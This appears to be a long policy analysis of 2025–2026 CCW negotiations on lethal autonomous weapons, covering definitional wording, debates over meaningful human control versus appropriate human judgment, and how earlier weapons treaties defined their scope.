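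Even an honest statement of purpose may become outdated. In den Bosch recalled the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers discovered was highly effective against tanks. The gun itself had not changed, but a treaty on guns "designed to" destroy tanks might never have covered it. Software makes such changes in use easier, since an army may be able to give a weapon a new target profile without altering its hardware.

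India, which did not treat "designed to" as a red line, preferred it to "primarily designed to". A munition built both to wreck vehicles and to kill the soldiers around them is designed to kill people, but its maker could say that its primary purpose is to wreck vehicles. The stricter phrase comes from the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, and India said it had led to differing views and litigation there.

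That morning, China had asked for a statement that LAWS are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. In the afternoon, after seeing the Chair's text, it proposed the stricter wording, which would cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". This was narrower than the lethality criterion in its 2018 paper, which did not mention the designer's purpose. Norway had already objected that language on design intent would limit the characterization to anti-personnel weapons.

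The ICRC preferred to keep the scope broad and deal with such weapons through its proposed ban on LAWS "designed or used" to target people. Because of the words "or used", a government could not avoid the ban by relabelling the weapon. Under China's definition, by contrast, an autonomous weapon for destroying tanks would fall outside every rule in the instrument.

### What a capability test may catch

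A capability test also has a drawback, because it may cover systems with several purposes. Suppose a drone normally needs its operator's approval for each strike but has a setting that lets it attack without approval. It is capable of autonomous attack even if its owner has never used the setting. It is harder to say whether a drone is capable of this if it would first need a software update. A government worried about broad rules could fairly ask how much modification the test allows for, since the word "capable" does not specify this.

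India was also concerned about civilian technology, and said many countries in the global South shared this concern. The characterization protects such technology to some extent because it covers only a combination that includes at least one weapon. A farmer's drone that recognises weeds is therefore not a LAWS, although its image-recognition program could be part of one. India also asked for the word "their" before "technological components", to tie the components more closely to the weapons. A design test would add little to this protection, since the makers of an image-recognition program may have had no military purpose even when an army uses it to select targets.

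India could accept "operate together to" as a bridge between "can" and "designed to". Ireland feared that readers would take the phrase to refer to design and intent, which is presumably why it could serve as a bridge. The United Kingdom, Russia, the United States, Pakistan and others asked for "can" to return. Russia and the United States wanted lethality in the text but supported a capability test, so states split differently over the word "lethal" than over design and capability. By the end of the day, Robert in den Bosch considered "can operate together" very close to consensus.

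### The wording of 4 September

On 4 September, the Group adopted the wording "is capable of" and left out the proposals for a design test, according to the United Nations transcript. It also kept subparagraph (b). The understandings that in den Bosch read out did not include the definition of lethality, which had been dropped before the December draft.

He also said that "is capable of" applies to how a system engages its target. He was most likely referring to a phrase about force in the opening sentence, and his remark fits either option he had left open on 31 August. It makes the choice between them less important, because even "with lethal force" would then describe what the system can do rather than what happens in a given attack.

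### An anti-drone gun under each wording

Suppose an army builds a gun that finds small drones and shoots them down without human approval. Its shells can also kill people. One day it destroys a drone over an empty field and nobody dies. On another day, soldiers load a target profile for human beings and point the gun at a trench. The table shows how each wording would classify the gun on each day, though some of the results are debatable.

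| Wording | Drone over an empty field | People in a trench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity to cause death, early September 2025 | LAWS | LAWS |
| "Can", with subparagraph (b), December 2025 | LAWS | LAWS |
| "Can", with "force" or "physical force" | LAWS | LAWS |
| "Can", with "lethal force" and subparagraph (b) | LAWS | LAWS |
| Russia's "causing death to a person", read literally | Not LAWS | LAWS if someone dies |
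| "Designed to" engage a target "with lethal force" | Arguable | Arguable |
| China's "designed primarily to cause death to persons" | Not LAWS | Not LAWS, unless the new profile counts as a new design |
| "Is capable of", as explained on 4 September 2026 | LAWS | LAWS |

All the wordings based on capability give the same result, with or without "lethal", because the shells can kill whatever the gun is aimed at. Under Russia's first proposal, the gun's status changes from one shot to the next. Russia's later suggestions avoid this if "lethal consequences" means consequences the system can cause, as Russia indicated.

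The wording that Israel and India favour can be read two ways here, because the designers meant the gun to fire deadly shells, but at drones. If "lethal force" refers to the shells, the gun is a LAWS on both days. If it refers to force meant for people, the gun falls outside the definition, at least until the soldiers change the profile.

China's wording excludes the gun from the definition even when it is shooting at people, as long as its owner can maintain that drones are its primary target. The wording would also exclude a radar-hunting munition. Even if the munition killed the radar's crew on every successful mission, its maker could truthfully say that its primary purpose was to destroy radars.

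## Meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment

A characterization determines which weapons count as LAWS, but not what people must do when they use one. Campaigners and many states want to require "meaningful human control" over the use of force, while US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". In September 2026 the Group settled on "control and human judgment" instead of either phrase, after a long argument about single words and, in the last week, about their order.

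### Where the phrases come from

The American phrase came first, in Directive 3000.09 of November 2012. The Pentagon required designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, took the wording as a sign that the Pentagon cares more about a commander's intent than about control. The directive is one government's instruction to its own officials, who decide what is appropriate.

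"Meaningful human control" entered the debate in April 2013 with *Killer Robots*, a commentary on British policy by the campaign group Article 36. The group had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots a year earlier, and it now included that ban in a wider demand for a legal obligation to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. The phrase put pressure on the British government, which maintained that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 (2015) replied that this control had to mean more than a person pressing a button when prompted by a computer. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group's papers with putting human control at the centre of the discussion.

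A duty to keep human control has one advantage over a ban, because it doesn't require a definition of a "fully autonomous weapon". Human Rights Watch (2018) told the Group that requiring meaningful human control over critical functions was effectively the same as prohibiting weapons that lack it. But the duty does require a definition of control. According to Article 36's *UK government*, the UK said ahead of the 2017 talks that working definitions of both LAWS and "human control" were an essential first step.

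### Control, judgment and the two adjectives

"Control" refers to power over a weapon and its effects, such as the ability to aim it, confine it to an area or stop it. "Judgment" refers to a person's decision about whether an attack is lawful and worth making, which may come hours before the weapon strikes. People can have either without the other. An operator who can abort strikes but approves every one by habit has control but exercises little judgment. A commander who studies a target for a day before firing a missile that nobody can recall has exercised judgment but has little control after launch.

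*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) derives the phrase "meaningful human control" from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. "Meaningful" therefore sets a minimum level of understanding and power that a person must have for their involvement to count as control.

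"Appropriate" lets the level of human judgment vary with the weapon and the situation. It presumably implies some minimum, since having no judgment at all would be inappropriate, but it doesn't specify that minimum. A minimum standard can also take account of context. A crew defending a ship against missiles may need less time for each decision than an officer attacking a town, and both may still meet the standard. "Appropriate" and "meaningful" therefore differ more in who decides whether the human role is sufficient than in their logic. A treaty standard of "meaningful" control would give other governments a basis for criticism, whereas the Pentagon applies "appropriate" to itself.

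### Attempts to give control a content

Article 36 wrote of control "over individual attacks", but others soon dropped that phrase. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that this left unclear what humans were supposed to control. It could be the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. An off switch may be enough for control over the weapon. Requiring control over the critical functions, read strictly, rules out every LAWS, because a LAWS by definition selects and engages targets without a human. Requiring control over each attack is less strict, but how strict depends on how much destruction counts as one attack.

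In a 2015 primer for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three elements of meaningful human control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful, and the weapon's design and testing and the operators' training are good enough to give them effective control. A commander could satisfy all three before launch. Roff and Moyes also wanted the potential for timely human intervention, which is harder to reconcile with a munition that nobody can recall.

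Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) found that most attempts to define the standard were either too permissive or too restrictive. Their example of a permissive one was the Dutch approach, under which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Such control helps little when forces pursue targets that appear after the planning, and it leaves the weapon unrestrained once released, possibly among civilians. The restrictive attempts prescribed one procedure for every autonomous weapon and every use, but a procedure strict enough for a drone that targets people in a city would make a ship's anti-missile gun useless.

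The ICRC avoids much of this difficulty by focusing on effects. In September 2026 it told the Group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. People must therefore be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC wants users to do this by restricting the types of targets and the duration, area and scale of an operation.

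Each restriction narrows the gap between what the commander knew at launch and what the weapon encounters. A shorter flight gives civilians less time to move into danger. A smaller area is easier to check beforehand. A target profile for warships matches fewer civilian objects than one for trucks. A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage from a mistake and requires a person to decide whether to continue. The ICRC does not specify how many minutes or square kilometres are acceptable, because that depends on the attack.

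These restrictions work better for objects than for people. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that identifying a legitimate human target can depend on subtle cues, such as tone of voice and body language, and that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes distinctively human judgment. It held that meaningful human control ensures that a person's perception informs each decision to use lethal force. Limits on time or area do not provide that perception. To address this, the ICRC proposes banning LAWS that target people, which allows it to ask for less control over other LAWS.

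### Crootof and Ekelhof

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that "meaningful human control" had become popular partly because nobody had settled what it required. People who agreed on the phrase could disagree about who must exercise control, when and over what. Crootof also saw a risk that a vague new principle would distort existing humanitarian law, and proposed interpreting the phrase to require at least what that law requires. Meaningful control would then have to let people distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh expected civilian harm and take precautions. This sets a definite minimum, but it also makes it harder to say what the phrase adds to existing law. *Meaningful Human Control* (2022), a paper in an EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium series, found no consensus in the CCW on whether the phrase added any value.

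Merel Ekelhof, who studied how armed forces choose targets, criticised delegates in 2019 for debating the meaning of control without looking at how armies exercise it. In a planned air strike, analysts, lawyers and commanders select and check the target well before a pilot takes off. The pilot relies on their work and may release a guided bomb without ever seeing the target. Anyone who looked only at the pilot would conclude that ordinary air strikes already lack meaningful human control. Ekelhof argued that an organisation distributes control among many people and stages.

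This is a good objection to any standard that demands a single attentive human at the moment of attack, but it does not show that distributed control is always enough. If each person in the chain assumes that someone else has checked for civilians, nobody has exercised judgment. The planned strike also differs from a search by an autonomous weapon, because analysts examined the building that the bomb hits.

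### The American objections of 2018

In an August 2018 working paper on human-machine interaction, the United States argued that a focus on control would obscure the real challenge, which is to make sure that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. An operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, for instance by reflexively approving whatever the system recommends. Automation can also serve human intentions better than manual control. A bomb that steers itself is more likely to hit the building its crew chose than one that falls unguided. Because no single level of human involvement suits every weapon and situation, the United States preferred the flexible word "appropriate".

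The example of the operator who acts by reflex is an objection to the term "control" alone, but not to "meaningful control", because Roff and Moyes had excluded the same operator in their second premise two years earlier. Campaigners also did not need to claim that people should steer every munition by hand. The argument about flexibility is stronger, and Amoroso and Tamburrini reached a similar conclusion about uniform procedures. But that argument supports rules that vary by weapon and situation, which states could write together instead of leaving each government to make its own.

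Miller notes that Karl Chang, speaking for the US mission in Geneva in March 2019, doubted whether anyone could determine the level of human control that IHL requires. The same doubt applies to "appropriate" judgment. Miller proposes defining the required control on the model of command responsibility, the doctrine that holds commanders liable for crimes they should have prevented. Courts applying that doctrine already use the facts of each case, not a numerical threshold, to decide whether a commander had effective control over subordinates.

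American opinion varies. DiNapoli (2026) argued in *The End of the Loop* that the Department of Defense should itself adopt meaningful human control of artificial intelligence.

### Two hours over a valley

Suppose a commander wants to destroy air-defence radars in a valley of a hundred square kilometres. A loitering munition will circle there for two hours and, without anyone approving the dive, dive on any transmitter that matches its library of hostile signals. If it finds none, it will disarm itself.

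Under meaningful human control, the commander has to understand which signals the library contains and how the munition might confuse them. The commander also needs recent information about civilians in the valley, and limits on time and area tight enough that the information stays valid. Most supporters of the standard would also want a way to call the munition off.

The Pentagon's directive requires many of the same steps. The military must first test the munition under realistic conditions. The munition must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or obtain further input. Whoever authorises its use must act with care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Both standards would therefore allow the release over an empty valley after a proper check, but not a launch by an officer who doesn't know what the munition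 attacks.

The two standards can lead to different conclusions when something changes during the flight. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, warned in an AFP interview carried in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* that such a munition might detonate on a radar located on infrastructure that civilians also use. The enemy might, for example, move a radar onto the roof of a busy railway station after ninety minutes. If the radio link works, both standards favour cancelling the attack. If jamming has cut the link, a defender of the American standard can say that the commander judged well with the information available and that nobody could feasibly have intervened. A supporter of meaningful control can answer that the risk of jamming was foreseeable, so the commander should have chosen a shorter flight or a munition that aborts its attack when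 it loses contact.

The standards may also differ if the commander releases six munitions, which hit four radars in separate villages. The commander needs to make only one judgment if the release counts as a single attack, but needs to know something about each village if it counts as four attacks and each requires control. These differences matter more as the flight gets longer and the area wider. They are small over two hours in a valley that soldiers are watching, but over two days and an entire province the standards would lead to very different orders.

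### The compromise wordings

The guiding principles of 2019 used a more neutral phrase, "human-machine interaction". Under the principles, this interaction could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and it should ensure that any use complied with international law. The phrase specified no amount of human involvement, so even just switching a weapon on would count as interaction.

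By 2025 the rolling text contained "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the campaigners' term, "control", with the American term, "judgment", and adapted the American qualifier "appropriate". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the UK, Brazil and the ICRC supported the phrase, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, and Austria and Belgium would have preferred "meaningful". The United States said that the term was new and that IHL did not require it. It also objected to combining judgment and control in a single standard, which it thought gave states more room to interpret the words differently. It wanted the Group to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures for carrying them out.

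| Date | Wording | What it asks of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019, guiding principles | Human-machine interaction | Some involvement, at any stage, that ensures lawful use |
| 2025, rolling text | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Both, at a level that depends on the context |
| July 2026, draft report | "Human judgement and control" | Both, though not constant direct control |
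| September 2026, adopted report | "Control and human judgment" | Human judgment, together with control that the phrase does not expressly call human |

In 2026 the Chair moved the reference to context out of the phrase and into a separate paragraph, then reversed the order of the two nouns. Belgium reminded the Group on 1 September that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise for delegations whose starting position was "meaningful human control".

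### Why the UK wanted "control" first

The word "human" naturally applies to both nouns in "human judgment and control", but only to judgment in "control and human judgment". The United Nations transcript of that afternoon shows that the UK liked the change for this reason. Its delegate said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Others include the rules a state uses to govern its forces and the limits it places on a weapon's capabilities and surroundings. In the UK's view, the judgment that applies the law had to remain human, and measures of control then put that judgment into effect. The UK feared that focusing on one responsible person at one moment would leave out the rest of this system.

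This resembles Ekelhof's account of distributed control, and it is a convincing description of how armies work. Pakistan did not dispute the description but drew a different conclusion. It argued that control is as human as judgment, because people set the area, the duration and the target profile, and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. If the text attached "human" only to judgment, someone could argue that a machine may control itself.

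Finland gave an example of this on the same afternoon, perhaps unintentionally. It said that every weapon has a point after which its operator can no longer abort the attack, but that the "self-control" of a LAWS could still abort it. Such an automatic abort may well save lives. Under the UK's preferred wording, it could itself count as control. In Pakistan's view, it counts only as a safeguard installed by people, who would still have to account for their own control.

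Israel's further reason for supporting the new order was that presenting human judgment and control as one concept might lead readers to infer that a human had to supervise the weapon throughout its operation. Australia also supported the new order, and regarded control and judgment as a means of complying with IHL rather than as a separate legal obligation. Norway was sceptical of the change but willing to accept it if the surrounding paragraphs preserved the substance. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control".

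Governments' positions on the wording do not match their positions on a treaty. China and Sri Lanka both wanted to restore the old word order, which put judgment before control. China considered human control the core of the provision, with judgment as a part of it. Sri Lanka wanted judgment first because it feared that control would otherwise become a technical matter detached from a commander's legal reasoning. A government's preference for the word "control" is therefore a poor guide to how much control it would accept in a binding rule.

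### A decision beforehand or the power to act later

The Chair's next sentence had more practical effect than the order of the nouns. It allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, as long as they determined, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use would comply with IHL. Pakistan thought this made the determination a substitute for control, since a state that predicted in good faith that an attack would be lawful would meet the requirement even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. The commander in the valley may have taken great care and still be unable to restrain the weapon once jamming starts.

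Ireland proposed that people must stay able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system", but specified that constant direct control was unnecessary. Singapore replied that an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland read "throughout the operation of the system" as requiring that an operator be able to step in at any point, and wanted to delete the phrase.

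Norway answered that Ireland's wording required people to be able to apply a judgment to the weapon at the time the law calls for it, but did not require constant supervision. On this reading, Singapore's example is less of a problem, because the crew decides whether to switch the defences to automatic and can switch them back when an airliner approaches, even though it cannot assess each incoming missile. But Norway's answer does not settle when the law calls for a new judgment. Norway pointed to the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which it understood to require reassessment as circumstances change. Israel saw no duty even to make a human determination for each use, and wanted the text to require only that the use comply with IHL.

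The United States took a position between these two. It proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, or otherwise monitor and intervene, "to the extent feasible". For the munition over the valley, the proposal would require the commander to use a working radio link but would not clearly forbid a launch without one.

### The list of measures

Whichever general phrase it used, the Group also had to decide what people should do. Paragraph 36 of the adopted report contains these measures. The table compares the list in the GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 with the Chair's drafts of September 2026, and includes one deletion from the adopted version that Human Rights Watch reported.

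| Measure | December 2025 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of command | Operate LAWS under a responsible chain of command and control | Kept, as an item of its own |
| Legal assessment | A human assesses legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | Moved to a separate item; the reference to ethics disappears |
| Limits on effects | Restrict targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Targets, duration and area stay; the Chair removes the number of engagements |
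| Mission parameters | The system may not change them significantly without human intervention | The system may not change them materially without a human |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, or self-destruction and similar mechanisms | Timely deactivation or neutralisation |
| Place and object | Keep to a defined perimeter and attack only military objects | Gone by July 2026 |

Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked the Chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements, while Denmark welcomed its removal. The Chair's text still partly covered the idea with the broader term "scale of the operation". The specific limit would have been useful in the case of the commander with six munitions, because it might have required new approval after the second or third radar.

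Delegations also disagreed about whether the list was compulsory. The ICRC regarded all the measures as a minimum for every LAWS, with details that vary from case to case. Australia could not accept a text that required them in all circumstances, and Israel wanted to introduce them with the words "can include, where appropriate". Pakistan offered to set the question aside as long as the text did not make the measures optional. Norway praised the Chair's introductory line because it made them neither mandatory nor optional.

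The United States was more specific than most states. It considered three measures always necessary under IHL: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, including civilian deaths and damage, and steps to limit civilian harm. It considered the draft's wording that people "can" limit a weapon's effects too weak, because the law requires them to do so where necessary. It wanted deactivation and intervention to be subject to feasibility. Although it had rejected the language of human control for years, the United States was proposing concrete controls, most of which supporters of that language would also want.

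### What Türkiye and Russia reserved

Shortly before the Group adopted the report on 4 September, Türkiye stated its understanding of these paragraphs. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that references to control and human judgment created no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also read the measure on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits a human had authorised beforehand.

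Nobody was asking for constant direct control by then, so that part of the statement made little difference to other delegations. The remark about self-protection matters more, because a drone that a human has authorised to defend itself might fire on people who approach it, and Türkiye could describe this as a function within the original mission. Its denial of any new standard also gives Türkiye an answer to any state that later cites the paragraphs to criticise a particular weapon.

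The following week, at the committee preparing the Review Conference, Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but said that states should decide on its specific forms and methods. In effect, this combines the campaigners' term "control" with the American idea of an "appropriate" level. If each state chooses the form of control, it can declare that any weapon it uses is under control.

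### What the Group lost with "meaningful"

Some participants noticed the change before the session ended, and UNODA listed a side event on 1 September about the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The Group had removed both the word "meaningful" and part of what supporters had said the standard meant.

In August the ICRC had asked states to preserve the measures listed under human judgment and control in their existing detail, and to keep the requirements of predictability and reliability, which it considered essential to making human control meaningful. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) likewise treated users' functional understanding of a system as a key component of the standard. The commander in the valley needs this understanding to know whether the munition might misidentify a civilian transmitter as a military one.

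Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the Group had removed the July draft's references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the adopted report. It attributed the weaker text to certain states, including Russia and the United States. In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the report still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. This requirement preserves the purpose of the deleted terms but gives weapons reviewers fewer specific properties to test.

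The Group also cut the reference to ethical considerations. For Human Rights Watch, human control matters partly because a machine cannot appreciate the value of the life it takes. On that view, an autonomous weapon would be wrong even if it complied perfectly with IHL. The Group's text, like the December draft, treats control and judgment as a means of complying with the law. That reason for requiring human involvement would no longer apply if engineers built a weapon that complied without it.

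The adopted wording better preserves the original idea in the case of a person who presses a button on a computer's instruction. As the United States itself argued in 2018, that person does not exercise judgment, so "human judgment" excludes the case even without "meaningful". The wording offers less protection when nobody can intervene after launch. A commander who studies the valley carefully and releases a munition that cannot be recalled has exercised human judgment, and the limits on time and area count as indirect control. If the radar then moves to the railway station, whether this judgment and control are sufficient depends on how strictly a government reads the measures in paragraph 36.

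## How earlier weapons treaties handled definitions

In five of the six earlier weapons treaties compared here, negotiators worked out the scope together with the rules. In the sixth, on nuclear weapons, they never defined the weapon. These treaties offer a way to test Russia's 2018 argument that states had to clarify a working definition of LAWS before the discussion could advance.

Earlier weapons treaties use different tests to define weapons. A design test depends on what the weapon was built to do, while a purpose test depends on what its owner keeps it for. An effect test depends on what the weapon does to people and objects. A technical threshold depends on something measurable, such as weight. The same weapon can meet one test but not another. For example, a shell filled with white phosphorus, which ignites on contact with air, may be designed to produce smoke but still burn people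 as badly as a weapon designed to burn them.

| Treaty | Test for the weapon | When negotiators settled it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | None | Never |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Purpose | Already in the British draft of 1969 |
| CCW protocol on incendiary weapons, 1980 | Main purpose of the design | Adopted with the rules |
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Any combat function of the design | During the final conference |
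| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | Design, plus effect on a person | Between March and September 1997 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Design, with technical thresholds for exclusions | In the last two weeks |

### Nuclear and biological weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" to anyone, according to a summary, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). The treaty does not define a nuclear weapon, but it defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev 1999) discusses that definition alongside the clauses on signature and entry into force. The negotiators had to define these states because the treaty gives them different duties from other states, but they could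 leave the weapon undefined because governments agreed on the clear cases. The phrase "other nuclear explosive devices" also prevented governments from avoiding the ban by claiming that a bomb was only for peaceful uses, such as digging canals.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has produced a long legal dispute over whether the United States may keep nuclear bombs in allied countries under "nuclear sharing" arrangements. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, calls the problem intractable. The two sides disagree about what counts as a transfer, but both accept that the bombs are nuclear weapons.

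In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction partly by their effect. According to the United Nations, the definition covered atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect". An effect test can cover weapons not yet invented, but it would not work for LAWS, because the damage to a tank or any other target looks the same whether a human or a machine chose to attack it.

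The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention faced a different problem, because a laboratory can use the same microbe to make a weapon or a vaccine. Article I therefore prohibits biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, as quoted in *Biological Weapons*, a page from UNRCPD, the UN's disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific. A laboratory could justify a few grams of anthrax bacteria for testing a vaccine, but hardly a tonne. The British draft of 1969 already contained this criterion, according to NTI, a US organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction.

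This is the strongest example in favor of settling scope early, but it gives little support for a definition separate from the ban. The purpose test is part of the prohibition itself, so nobody could have agreed on it without also agreeing on what to ban. In 2018, the Group took the opposite approach to LAWS by seeking a characterization that would not prejudge policy.

Purpose is hard to observe from outside, and parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have disagreed about borderline cases. The convention covers equipment designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes. Switzerland, noting that hardly any equipment has only that use, reserved the right to decide for itself which items the definition covered. The United States objected that states should not make such decisions unilaterally. It held that the convention covered items whose design showed either that they could have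 no other use or that they were intended to be capable of hostile use. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* says that few items would meet those criteria. PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents* identifies other unclear cases, such as agents that alter behaviour and uses in peacekeeping or counter-terrorism.

### The word "primarily"

The outcome of three later negotiations depended partly on the word "primarily". The CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury to persons". It excludes munitions with "incidental" incendiary effects, such as illuminants, tracers and smoke. It also excludes shells and bombs that combine blast or fragments with an added incendiary effect, if that effect is meant for military objectives such as armoured vehicles and not for burning people.

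Critics think Protocol III's definition of incendiary weapons leaves out white phosphorus, one of the most harmful incendiary substances still in use. Human Rights Watch's *The Need to Re-Visit Protocol III on Incendiary Weapons* (2010), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, describes Israel's use of American M825E1 artillery shells in Gaza in 2008 and 2009. Each shell burst in the air and scattered burning wedges of white phosphorus to a radius of about 125 metres. Experts class the shell as a smoke munition, and the Israeli military said it had used white phosphorus only for smoke screens. Human Rights Watch replied that an outsider can hardly tell whether the burning was the main effect or an incidental one. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *Incendiary Weapons*, some governments, including the United States, think white phosphorus munitions fall outside the protocol even when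 soldiers use them deliberately to burn. The definition allows this reading because it classes munitions by their design rather than their use.

Human Rights Watch's *Strengthening Humanitarian Protections* (2011) proposed defining incendiary weapons by their effects instead. That definition would cover the Gaza shells, but the parties would have to decide how much burning qualified a weapon, or every signal flare might count. Smoke also has protective uses, and the Israeli military maintained that smoke had often made more dangerous explosive munitions unnecessary. The drafters had named smoke among the exclusions, so the gap is at least partly deliberate, and any party can block a change under the consensus rule.

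The next CCW protocol to ban a weapon, on blinding lasers, nearly repeated the wording. In January 1995 an expert group's draft prohibited lasers "primarily designed to blind", although the United States still opposed any protocol. On 1 September the US Department of Defense changed its policy and prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It took this phrase to the Review Conference in Vienna three weeks later. Doswald-Beck (1996) recounts in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that the delegates there discovered they understood "specifically" differently. The Americans took it to mean that blinding was one of the weapon's functions, the French thought blinding had to be the only one, and the British would have preferred "primarily".

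The ICRC argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word that would also be hard to translate, and urged the delegates to write the American meaning into the text. They had done so by 5 October, nine days after the first session on the protocol. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers lasers specifically designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The delegates therefore agreed on a ban before they agreed on exactly which lasers it covered.

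The added words made a practical difference. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser. Its stated primary objective was to detect and jam optical sights, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Its maker could have defended it easily under "primarily designed", but less easily under the final wording. On the same day, 5 October, the Army received an order to stop the programme. The added words would also help with the gun in the 2026 dispute over "designed to" if its designers had given it a setting for shooting people as well as drones.

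The delegates also had to define blindness, and the United States wanted a precise figure so that states could judge compliance. They chose visual acuity of less than 20/200, meaning a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. A specialist in laser injuries told them that this scale measures blurring, as with cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. Although the figure does not measure laser injuries very well, they kept it because no other measure had international recognition, and added a description of seriously disabling, irreversible loss of sight.

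Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* noted that the protocol still allows lasers that attack optical equipment and blind someone incidentally. Doswald-Beck argued that blinding a person who is using binoculars could hardly be incidental, because the laser does nothing to the binoculars and passes straight through them into the user's eyes. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that because the protocol bans only one particular effect, a laser that burns a soldier to death remains lawful.

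The negotiators of the landmine ban began with an existing definition and changed it. The CCW's amended mines protocol of May 1996 described an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. The ICRC feared that a government would avoid the label for an obvious anti-personnel mine by claiming that it had another primary purpose. When Austria drafted a complete ban later that year, it first kept the definition. Opinion at a meeting in February 1997 was about evenly divided, and Austria removed "primarily" in its draft of 14 March (Maslen and Herby 1998, *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*). In exchange, the draft exempted anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which explode if someone tampers with them. Germany and more than twenty other delegations had earlier said that "primarily" was meant to exempt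 these mines.

A definition that states could accept for a set of restrictions was too loose for a ban. This supports the 2017 American argument that lawyers should write a definition for a specific rule, and suggests that a definition agreed in advance may need rewriting once the rule changes.

The final conference, held in Oslo in September 1997, rejected several further exceptions. Australia wanted to exempt mines whose effects could be limited to combatants, but delegates did not believe such mines existed. They agreed that an improvised device counts as an anti-personnel mine if it functions as one, whatever its original purpose.

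The exemption for anti-handling devices later caused disputes. The definition quoted in Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* covers devices that activate when someone tampers with a mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb[s]" it. Several states concluded that a mine that an unintentional touch can set off is an anti-personnel mine. Campaigners have continued to press this reading since the Oslo negotiations, because a government could otherwise call a mine that kills passers-by an anti-vehicle mine and keep it.

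### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters smaller explosive munitions over an area. In November 2007 Russia told the CCW's parties that it was unsure there was a basis for negotiations, because they had not agreed on a definition of the weapon. Two months later, Russia led consultations on a working definition. These produced a single page with 40 square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and more than 50 possible combinations, according to Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*.

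A separate group of states had started from the harm instead. In February 2007, 46 countries committed in Oslo to prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" by the end of 2008. This phrase defined the weapons by their effect and was too vague for a treaty, and states with stockpiles argued that some of their own munitions were acceptable. The organisers then dropped the reference to unacceptable harm. Their draft of late 2007 covered cluster munitions in general and left three places for exclusions. By the end of a meeting in Vienna that December, exclusions for non-explosive submunitions had filled two of them. The third, paragraph 2(c), stayed open until the final conference in Dublin in May 2008.

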